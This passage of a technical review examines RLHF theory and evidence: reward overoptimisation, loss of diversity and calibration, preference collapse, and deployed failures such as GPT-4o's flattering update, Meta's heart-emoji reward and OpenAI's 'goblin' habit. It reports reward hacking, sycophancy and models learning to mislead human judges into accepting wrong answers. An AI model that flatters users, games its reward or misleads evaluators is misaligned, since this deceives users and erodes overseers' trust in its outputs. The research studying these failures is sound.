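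Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama 3.3 and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by 40%.

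Returns clearly diminish steeply, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, which is not significantly different from the fit using √(log M). For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better when labels had no noise. When about a third of the labels differed from the gold ranking, the fit fell to around 95% or 96%, and log M fit slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy.

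The experiment also does not match the theorem closely. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so their datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. The fit therefore describes the effect of adding prompts, not of adding comparisons per prompt. They also evaluated the proxies on new prompts, whose responses did not appear in the training data. Taken literally, the theorem allows no gain on such responses. The proxies succeeded because they generalised from one text to another, which the theory represents only through p.

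### Which predictions held up

The square-root bound fits the experiments, but it constrains some of them much more than others. Gao and colleagues' proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL. Best-of-n comes close to the bound in theory, but PPO does not. Coste and colleagues' PPO runs reached divergences of up to about 150 nats, where the bound allows a gain of 17 standard deviations. In such runs, the quality of the reward model limits the true gain long before the bound does.

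The theory of coverage also predicts the value of fresh data correctly, as Wolf and colleagues' results with 1,000 new comparisons per round show.

The model of independent errors with light tails can't explain the decline in the gold score, because it predicts no decline. Gao and colleagues suggest that independent noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, and that the later decline comes from the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data. The lists and overlong summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues report are examples of errors that depend on the kind of response.

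Aouad and colleagues' theory does not explain the decline either, because it assumes a proxy that gives each response its expected true reward given the data. For any policy, the average proxy reward then equals the average true reward, so more optimisation can stop helping but cannot hurt on average. The decline occurs with real proxies because they are not calibrated in this way on the responses that optimisation favours.

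These experiments say little about whether reward and reference likelihood rise together, because the KL divergence alone does not show which way likelihood moved.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is also a neural network, and is often similar to the proxies. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both, and acknowledge that correlations between reward models might make their results unrepresentative. Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem. They judged the same policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human data, and with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2's judgements revealed more reward hacking. A gold model that shares the proxies' errors can therefore hide overoptimisation, and its scores may make a policy look better than people would find it.

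The design also leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. Labellers can prefer an answer that merely looks correct, and when a gold model is trained on their choices, that preference becomes part of the "true" reward. Gao and colleagues' gold model also produced the same label every time for the same pair, whereas human labellers often disagree.

Most of the evidence comes from small models that give one answer to one prompt. The trained policies in the gold-reward and DPO experiments had between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues used newer models and a much larger gold model, but they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one. Gao and colleagues say their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they advise caution in extrapolating their curves to systems that could.

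## Measurements of diversity and calibration in trained models

Language models usually give less varied answers after preference training, and their probabilities predict their accuracy less well. Optimising the RLHF objective exactly could cause much of this, because a small β turns a slight preference into near-certainty and people tend to prefer familiar text. But some training runs collapse onto one of several equally good answers, which would not happen at the objective's exact optimum.

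### What reweighting predicts

If RLHF only reweights the reference model, a formula gives the change in variety. With η = 1/β as before, differentiating the entropy of the tilted distribution gives

dH/dη = −Cov_η(log π_ref, r) − η · Var_η(r)

At η = 0, only the covariance affects how entropy changes. If the reward favours answers that the reference model rarely writes, entropy rises at first. In the three-answer example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, it climbs from 0.90 to about 1.09 near β = 1, then falls towards zero as β shrinks further. If the reward favours common answers, entropy falls from the start. A fall in entropy therefore does not prove that training went wrong.

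The tilted distribution also gives a positive probability to every response that the reference model can write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few of many good answers. That conclusion depends on what counts as collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two responses that are equally probable under the reference model but differ in reward by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, the higher-reward response becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other, which will almost never be sampled even though its probability is still positive.

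### Measured variety

In the best-known comparison, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found RLHF-trained models less diverse than supervised fine-tuned ones, as *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. Comparing with a supervised model separates the effect of RLHF from that of the fine-tuning before it. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes narrowing as a typical result of alignment objectives.

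In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They drew 30 responses per prompt and scored how much the responses differed in meaning, out of 100. When the prompt asked for one response at a time, the average scores were 11.4 for poems, 22.2 for stories and 30.0 for jokes. Asking for five jokes in one reply raised the joke score to 58.8, and asking for five jokes with their probabilities raised it to 62.5.

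The models could therefore still produce the other jokes, but training had made them improbable as answers to a request for a single joke. Asking for probabilities may add little, since most of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2% with a version that also asked for probabilities, while Llama 8B did slightly better when asked for probabilities.

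*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can be either less or more varied than the human text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct the error in either direction. Whether narrowing appears also depends on how it is measured. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions.

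| Model | Training reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |

Both algorithms made the wording more varied but the meaning less varied. The change in the number of distinct kinds of answer was small relative to the standard error of about 0.25. Counting only repeated phrases would have suggested that reinforcement learning increases diversity.

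### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Researchers can check this on multiple-choice questions by reading the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. Chaudhari and colleagues note that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF may undo this by shifting probability towards the more likely answers. The best-known example is in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), where the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was much less so.

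*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also found that a Mistral 7B model trained with DPO was clearly less calibrated than the supervised model it started from. This was true on both MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

Perfect optimisation can produce this overconfidence. Suppose the reference model correctly gives answer A a probability of 70% and B 30%. Labellers also choose A 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 points. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives A a probability of 99.99%, although A is still right only 70% of the time. The model's top answer is the same as before, so its accuracy is unchanged.

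In this example the optimum is the original distribution raised to the 11th power, so sampling at a temperature of 11 would restore the original exactly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* notes that adjusting the temperature works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. This would be expected if training had mainly sharpened the probabilities. If training had also changed which answers are likely, no single temperature could restore the original distribution.

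### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask whether a trained model's answers match the split of human preferences. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, and the reference model is evenly split, the optimal policy gives the first answer 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. They call the extreme case, where the minority's answer virtually disappears, preference collapse.

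Xiao and colleagues' argument holds even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. A larger β does not solve the problem either. At β = 1 the exponent no longer exaggerates the majority, but the optimum multiplies human preferences by the reference model's probabilities, so it inherits any bias in the reference model. They also show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same general family leaves the bias in place, and add that stopping training early cannot fully remove it because the target itself is biased.

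They then look for a penalty whose optimum does match the split. The desired distribution is

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

where the sum is over all responses y′. For two responses this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Xiao and colleagues write down the condition that a penalty must satisfy for this to be the optimum, which is a differential equation, and solve it. Apart from terms that matter less, the solution is to add −log π(y) to each response's reward. Its average is the policy's entropy, so the new objective is E[r(y)] + H(π). The reference likelihood has dropped out, and the entropy has a weight of exactly 1.

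To compare the objectives, suppose the reference model writes answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and 60% of people prefer B.

| Objective | Probability of B at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, β = 1 | 14% |
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.1 | 86% |
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.01 | over 99.99% |
| Entropy weight 1, reference-likelihood weight 0.1 | 55% |
| Entropy weight 1, no reference likelihood | 60% |

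Standard RLHF would reach 60% on this prompt at a β of about 0.16, but a prompt with a different reference split would need a different β.

Dropping the reference likelihood creates a problem that doesn't appear in an example with only two answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Without the reference model to exclude these strings, fluent answers would have to score roughly 1,000 points higher than nonsense to appear at all. In practice, Xiao and colleagues therefore use a version that applies only to responses that resemble natural language.

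In tests with PPO, the method reduced the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method is designed to reduce this divergence, so the improvement shows that it works roughly as intended but does not show that users preferred the results. The divergence would be zero at an exact optimum of the unrestricted objective, so either training stopped well short of the optimum or restricting the method to natural language changed the optimum.

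### Separate weights for entropy and likelihood

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead attributes the loss of diversity to the penalty's single coefficient, β, which sets both the pull towards the reference model and the reward for variety. A developer who wants a weak pull must therefore accept an equally weak reward for variety. Published values of β are typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises human preferences to a power between 10 and 100.

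The paper's remedy is a separate, larger entropy weight α. At the exact optimum, this raises the standard solution's whole-response probabilities to the power β/α, which keeps the responses in the same order of probability. Raising the sampling temperature has a similar effect, but ordinary temperature rescales one token at a time, which can change that order and let one bad token derail the rest of a text.

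When prompted for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming her Amelia. At a token temperature of 1.4, it produced new names but also strings of non-words. The model trained with α at twice β varied the names and relationships and stayed fluent. A larger test on Mistral 7B Instruct plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. Separate weights gave a better trade-off than DPO with temperature in all nine plots, and in six of them also beat every sampling method the researchers tried.

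Variety also helps when a model has many attempts at a hard problem. With 128 attempts at the hardest grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, training with separate weights beat standard DPO by 10% and temperature-adjusted DPO by 4%. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because the most likely answer is usually right. Modestly increasing α relative to β also made the models better calibrated than even the supervised model they started from, while keeping accuracy about the same as DPO's.

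These results support the remedy more strongly than the theory behind it. When the researchers raised α to 11 times β, most of the text still made sense. The exact optimum at that setting would raise the reference model's probabilities to the power 1/11, which nearly erases the difference between fluent text and noise, so the trained models can't have been close to it. This is probably because a DPO-style loss compares only labelled responses, which are nearly all fluent, and so never pushes the policy towards gibberish.

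### Narrow targets and narrow runs

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary settings specify a narrow target, so correct training makes a model less varied. When rewards differ, a small β concentrates the target on the highest-scoring answers. When rewards are equal, as in mathematics problems where every correct answer scores 1, two correct answers keep the ratio they had under the reference model whatever β is, so the rarer one stays just as rare relative to the other.

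For unequal rewards, β decides which response comes out ahead. Two responses are equally probable at the optimum when

β = [ r(b) − r(a) ] / [ log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b) ]

In one simulation, a common response scores 0.75, a rarer one scores 1, and their reference log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95. The formula gives a switching point of β = 0.132, and the preferred response did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

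"Collapse" can mean that training removed variety the reference model had, or that the target distribution isn't diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. By that standard, a target that preserves the reference model's 99:1 ratio between two correct answers has collapsed, even though training removed none of that model's variety.

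In one of their experiments, the model's answers lost variety even though the training target preserved it. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. The optimum therefore keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the standard runs instead ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the reference model favoured.

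The objective does little to prevent this. If a policy stops giving all correct answers except one, which made up a share s of them, J falls by β · log(1/s). For an even split, that is 0.02 at β = 0.03 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001, compared with a reward of 1. Sampling noise can outweigh this difference. The policy-gradient update also adds a bias towards common answers. In the earlier example with two correct answers, it turned a 2:1 ratio into about 15:1.

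Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the choice of divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which is "mode-seeking", meaning that it penalises a policy heavily for writing what the target excludes but only lightly for missing some of what it includes. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) makes a similar case for tasks where a program checks the answers, and proposes other divergences.

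GX-Chen and colleagues reply that mode-seeking is a property of restricted models. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks can match only one of them, whereas a flexible model can match both, so minimising the KL divergence in either direction gives the same distribution. They also found that reversing the KL penalty did not by itself prevent the loss of diversity. Their argument is correct for a fully trained network but less convincing for a run that stops early, because the result then still depends on the path taken towards the target.

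*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's probability of the response. If that probability is held fixed during each update, the update becomes Σ r(y) · ∇log π(y), which is maximum-likelihood training on responses weighted by their rewards. At the optimum, each response has a probability proportional to its reward.

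GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. They pick one good response z as an anchor and give every other response above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β · [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

With this change, multiplying exp(reward/β) by π_ref(y) gives the same number for every good response, so the optimal policy gives them all equal probability, however likely each was under the reference model. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. On the creative questions, the number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.14 with the usual KL penalty and 4.62 with the reversed one, compared with 3.88 for RLOO, but variety of meaning did not improve.

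### Typicality bias

The reward itself can favour familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* cites psychological evidence that people like what is easy to process, and models the learned reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + a · log π_ref(y) + c

where a measures the bias, which the paper calls typicality bias, and c depends only on the prompt. (The paper writes α for a, but here α is the entropy weight.) Substituting this into the tilted distribution gives

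π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp( (a/β) · log π_ref(y) )

The last factor is π_ref(y) to the power a/β, and c cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good responses, the optimum is the reference distribution raised to a power above 1. Suppose A, B and C are now equally good single-token responses and a is 0.57.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reference log-likelihood | Entropy |
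|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.75 | 0.72 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.52 | 0.05 |

In this case RLHF does raise reward and reference likelihood together. The learned reward increases because likelihood is part of it, true quality stays the same, and variety pays for the gain. More generally, the covariance that decides whether likelihood rises becomes

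Cov(r, log π_ref) = Cov(r_true, log π_ref) + a · Var(log π_ref)

The bias adds a positive term that can outweigh a true reward favouring unusual answers. Tan and colleagues reported a negative correlation, which is compatible with this because it comes from changing how one samples from a finished model.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates *a* from HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. Using 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings, it tests whether the more typical response, the one with higher probability under a base model, was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

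The bias is real in these data, but equally correct answers can differ in quality. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, and the estimate would count that as bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes the related point that collecting more comparisons does not remove the bias, since even a perfectly estimated reward would reflect the labellers' preference for conventional text.

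A larger problem is that the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the researchers fitted the average log-probability per token. The two are equal only for single-token answers. For a 100-token response, a bias of 0.57 on the average amounts to 0.0057 on the total, so at β = 0.1 the exponent is 1.06 rather than 6.7, which is a mild sharpening. The effect is stronger for short texts trained with a weak penalty. For a 20-token joke at β = 0.01, the exponent is about 3.9.

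The per-token version is also more plausible. If the bias of 0.57 applied to total log-likelihood, 100 extra tokens at one nat each would lower an answer's reward by about 57 points, yet RLHF often makes answers longer. If reward depends on average likelihood, training can favour more predictable words while the likelihood of whole responses falls because they are longer. Whether reward and likelihood rise together then depends on whether one divides log-likelihood by length.

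### Telling a faithful optimum from a failed run

Researchers can distinguish a narrow target from bad optimisation if they have the policy, the reference model and the reward model. At the exact optimum, the quantity

D(y) = β · log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − r(y)

is the same for every response to a prompt, because it equals −β log Z. Nobody has to compute Z to check whether D varies. For example, suppose two answers have equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, β is 0.1, and the policy writes one of them 99 times as often as the other. D then differs by 0.46 between them, so the policy is not at the optimum. The test should include responses drawn from the reference model, because samples from a collapsed policy would leave out the answers it has dropped. A run can also fail the test because its code puts the k3 estimate of the penalty in the loss and so aims at a different optimum.

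Repeating the training run is an easier check. The optimum is unique, so if runs with the same settings settle on different answers, at least one of them has not reached it.

When a program marks answers right or wrong, diversity can also be measured by comparing accuracy on one attempt with the chance of solving a problem in several. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that the first commonly rises during training while the second falls. The exact optimum of the objective would raise both on every training problem that the reference model solves only some of the time. If success in several attempts falls on the training problems, the optimiser has failed to reach that optimum. If it falls only on new problems, the policy may have generalised badly, since the objective does not constrain it there.

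A policy can pass all these checks and still produce a narrow range of responses because the reward model favours typical text. To detect this, researchers would need to take responses that people rate as equally good and check whether the reward model scores the more typical ones higher. If it does, a better optimiser would make the policy narrower.

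## Evidence from deployed systems

Developers' accounts show that RLHF can fail in products with hundreds of millions of users, and that these failures can go undetected in pre-release tests. The accounts seldom show which component failed, because an update usually changes the rewards, the data and the training run together. The best-studied failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the user is wrong. Theory and experiments with human judges trace it to how people compare answers.

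### The GPT-4o withdrawal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update.

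In that statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a fuller account. It explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, among other things. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift larger because they can favour agreeable answers.

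The tilted distribution shows how changes to the reward that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, β is 0.1, and the combined reward scores flattering answers 0.3 points below the others. The optimal policy then flatters 1% of the time. A change that raises the score of flattering answers by 0.2 points increases this to 8%, still below the reference model's rate. Two such changes together increase it to 40%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its reward weights, but even a perfect optimiser would produce this kind of jump.

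Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, found no problem, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gave it to a small group and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the model because of users' positive response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

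The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the new reward. A policy that learns to please raters without helping them will do well on both the ratings and the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues had found this weakness in a gold model trained on the same human data as the proxies it was meant to check. OpenAI later wrote that the expert testers who felt uneasy had picked up on a problem that its other tests and metrics missed.

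OpenAI concluded that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality should be able to block a release even when the metrics look good. It promised to change its review process by testing for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing and trying some releases with volunteers first. The first statement also promised to change training by giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure and so harder to turn into a reward.

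The incident is strong evidence that a bad update can pass a large company's internal checks and reach the public, but weak evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no runs that added the changes one at a time. Neither account covers whether training used a KL penalty, so outsiders can't tell whether a larger β would have helped.

### Changing one reward weight

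In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta isolated the effect of one reward by training three versions of a chatbot that differed only in that reward's weight. They gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

The reward came from the heart emoji that users of Meta AI can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts users actually gave. But none had been trained directly for hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the score behaves once a policy optimises it.

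The rest of the recipe resembles InstructGPT's. It uses a helpfulness reward model fitted to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, a safety reward model fitted to comparisons by expert annotators, and a KL penalty. Instead of using PPO, it repeatedly draws four responses and trains on the best one. One round of best-of-4 shifts the distribution of responses by at most 0.64 nats in KL divergence, but the run had about 10,000 steps, so this per-round limit does not keep the final policy close to its starting point.

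| Version | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Heart weight | Change in hearts from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

Training therefore increased the rewarded outcome among real users, not just the reward model's scores. The absolute gain is small. If the baseline rate was about 0.1%, 28% more hearts means about three more per 10,000 messages.

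Both versions scored lower than the baseline on helpfulness and safety, and the aggressive version lost the most helpfulness. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the gain in hearts as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The tone also became noticeably more bubbly. When the heart reward was optimised too strongly, the model learned to end its messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use a heart to close a conversation. The heart model also gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset the problem.

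Only one weight changed, so that change probably caused the side effects. The experiment cannot separate faults in the model that predicts hearts from faults in using hearts as a training signal. Even a perfect predictor of hearts would probably favour a warm goodbye. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the product a week or two later. This correlation across users does not show that getting people to give more hearts makes them more satisfied.

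The Meta and OpenAI accounts show that major products still used rewards based on human approval in 2025, as one signal among several. The KL penalty's status is less clear. Meta's recipe includes one, OpenAI's account doesn't mention one, and some recipes for tasks that a program can check leave it out.

### Where the goblins came from

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words appeared in metaphors, and they became even more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause.

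ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which might explain some of the difference. OpenAI then compared how each reward scored responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the responses containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

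Responses with goblins scored above average for the same prompt, so training made them more common, as the covariance rule predicts. This did not require the reward to target goblins explicitly. Comparing responses to the same task is the right test because only differences in reward within a prompt matter.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions also increased without them, by nearly the same proportion. The objective does not prevent this, and because the same parameters handle every prompt, a habit learned on one can carry over to another. OpenAI also found that the habit could spread through supervised fine-tuning, which reused text generated during reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as other overused creatures such as raccoons, trolls and pigeons.

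That second route matters because once a habit enters the supervised data, the reference model has it too, and the KL penalty for moving away from that model helps preserve it. Mentions of goblins, which began as a departure from the starting model, then have a high likelihood under the reference model. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

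OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

The evidence about the cause is better here than for GPT-4o because OpenAI checked the suspect reward directly and tracked the habit during training. The explanation of how the habit spread is still an inference from the parallel rise. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was trained on human comparisons, so the case is evidence that a flawed reward can affect a product's behaviour, but not that human judgement caused the flaw.

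### How comparisons come to reward agreement

Human judgement is the main suspected cause of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the problem from the labeller's choice to the trained policy. It cites a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

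Let A(y) be 1 if a response endorses the user's mistaken belief and 0 if it corrects it. With β as the weight on the penalty (Shapira and colleagues use the letter for its inverse), the exact optimum changes the rate of agreement by

E_π*[A] − E_ref[A] = Cov_ref( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The earlier covariance rule gives the rate of change at the current policy. This formula gives the total change and needs only the reference model's responses. If p is the share of those responses that agree, the change equals

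p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses and m₀ the average over corrections. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is larger.

When β is small, a mild preference among labellers for agreement can produce a policy that almost always agrees. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing response over the correction 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5 points. If the reference model agrees with 20% of mistaken users, the optimal policy agrees with 29% of them at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.1.

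Shapira and colleagues say that the amplification effectively disappears when the reference model is confident of the facts, because the factor p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds only when the penalty is strong. If the reference model agrees 0.1% of the time, the same reward gap raises that rate to 0.16% at β = 1 but to 13% at β = 0.1.

When optimisation is weak, the exponential is nearly a straight line, so the outcome depends on whether agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap in average reward equals the average log-odds with which labellers choose agreement over correction. A reward model trained on enough data therefore reproduces the labellers' bias in full. If the Bradley-Terry model describes labellers badly, the bias must exceed a margin that depends on the size of the misfit to guarantee a positive gap. For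 example, if all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by 0.02 on average, log-odds above 0.22 are enough, which corresponds to choosing agreement about 55% of the time.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses score 1 point above every correction and the tenth scores 10 points below. Agreement wins about 66% of comparisons, but its average reward is 0.1 points lower. Shapira and colleagues use a construction like this to show that sycophancy can fall even when labellers usually prefer it. In this example, though, sycophancy falls only when β is above about 50. At any β developers would use, the optimal policy avoids the few low-scoring responses and agrees more often.

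Rare high scores can also reverse the direction of change. If every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 3, a model that starts out agreeing half the time will agree 70% of the time after training with a penalty of β = 1. At β = 0.2 it will agree less than 1% of the time, because the few corrections that score 3 outweigh the agreeing responses. A small test with a strong penalty may therefore fail to predict even the direction of change in a full training run.

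Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. Labellers may find it more supportive or polite, or they may share the user's mistaken belief. The second effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and the researchers conjecture, but do not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models. ChatGPT users who give thumbs-up ratings are judging answers to their own prompts, so if the conjecture is right, their ratings are a riskier signal than the judgements of hired labellers.

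### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions where the user either adds a guess or challenges the model's answer by asking if it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with three open reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three models, regardless of size.

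So these models scored corrections above agreement on most prompts. Training on them would make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, and the overall effect depends on the sizes of the score gaps as well as their number. With best-of-n selection, as the theory predicts, increasing n raised sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and lowered it on the others. Across all prompts, a Llama 3 8B model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

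Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this measurement. They produced the two sets of responses with different instructions, one to support the user and one to put accuracy first, so the agreeing answers may also have been warmer or more confident. The reward models might have been scoring style rather than agreement. Some questions also had no factual answer, such as an example prompt in the paper that asks for the model's favourite colour.

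Their remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing response to a mistaken user:

λ = β · log( m₁ / m₀ ), or zero if m₁ is not larger than m₀

In the example with the 0.5-point gap, λ is 0.5, which cancels the gap and returns the agreement rate to 20%. Of all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. The theorem does not guarantee any improvement on the reference model, which may already be sycophantic. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs. A policy trained against an imperfect detector can learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as selective framing. The paper leaves testing the correction to future work.

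### Answers that people wrongly accept

Sycophancy is agreement with a belief the user already holds. RLHF can also make a model better at convincing people that its own wrong answers are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with PPO on two reward models. One was specific to the task and was trained on judgments of such arguments by people who had no time limit. The other was general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and was rewarded when a program passed two simple tests,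 chosen to imitate how people check code.

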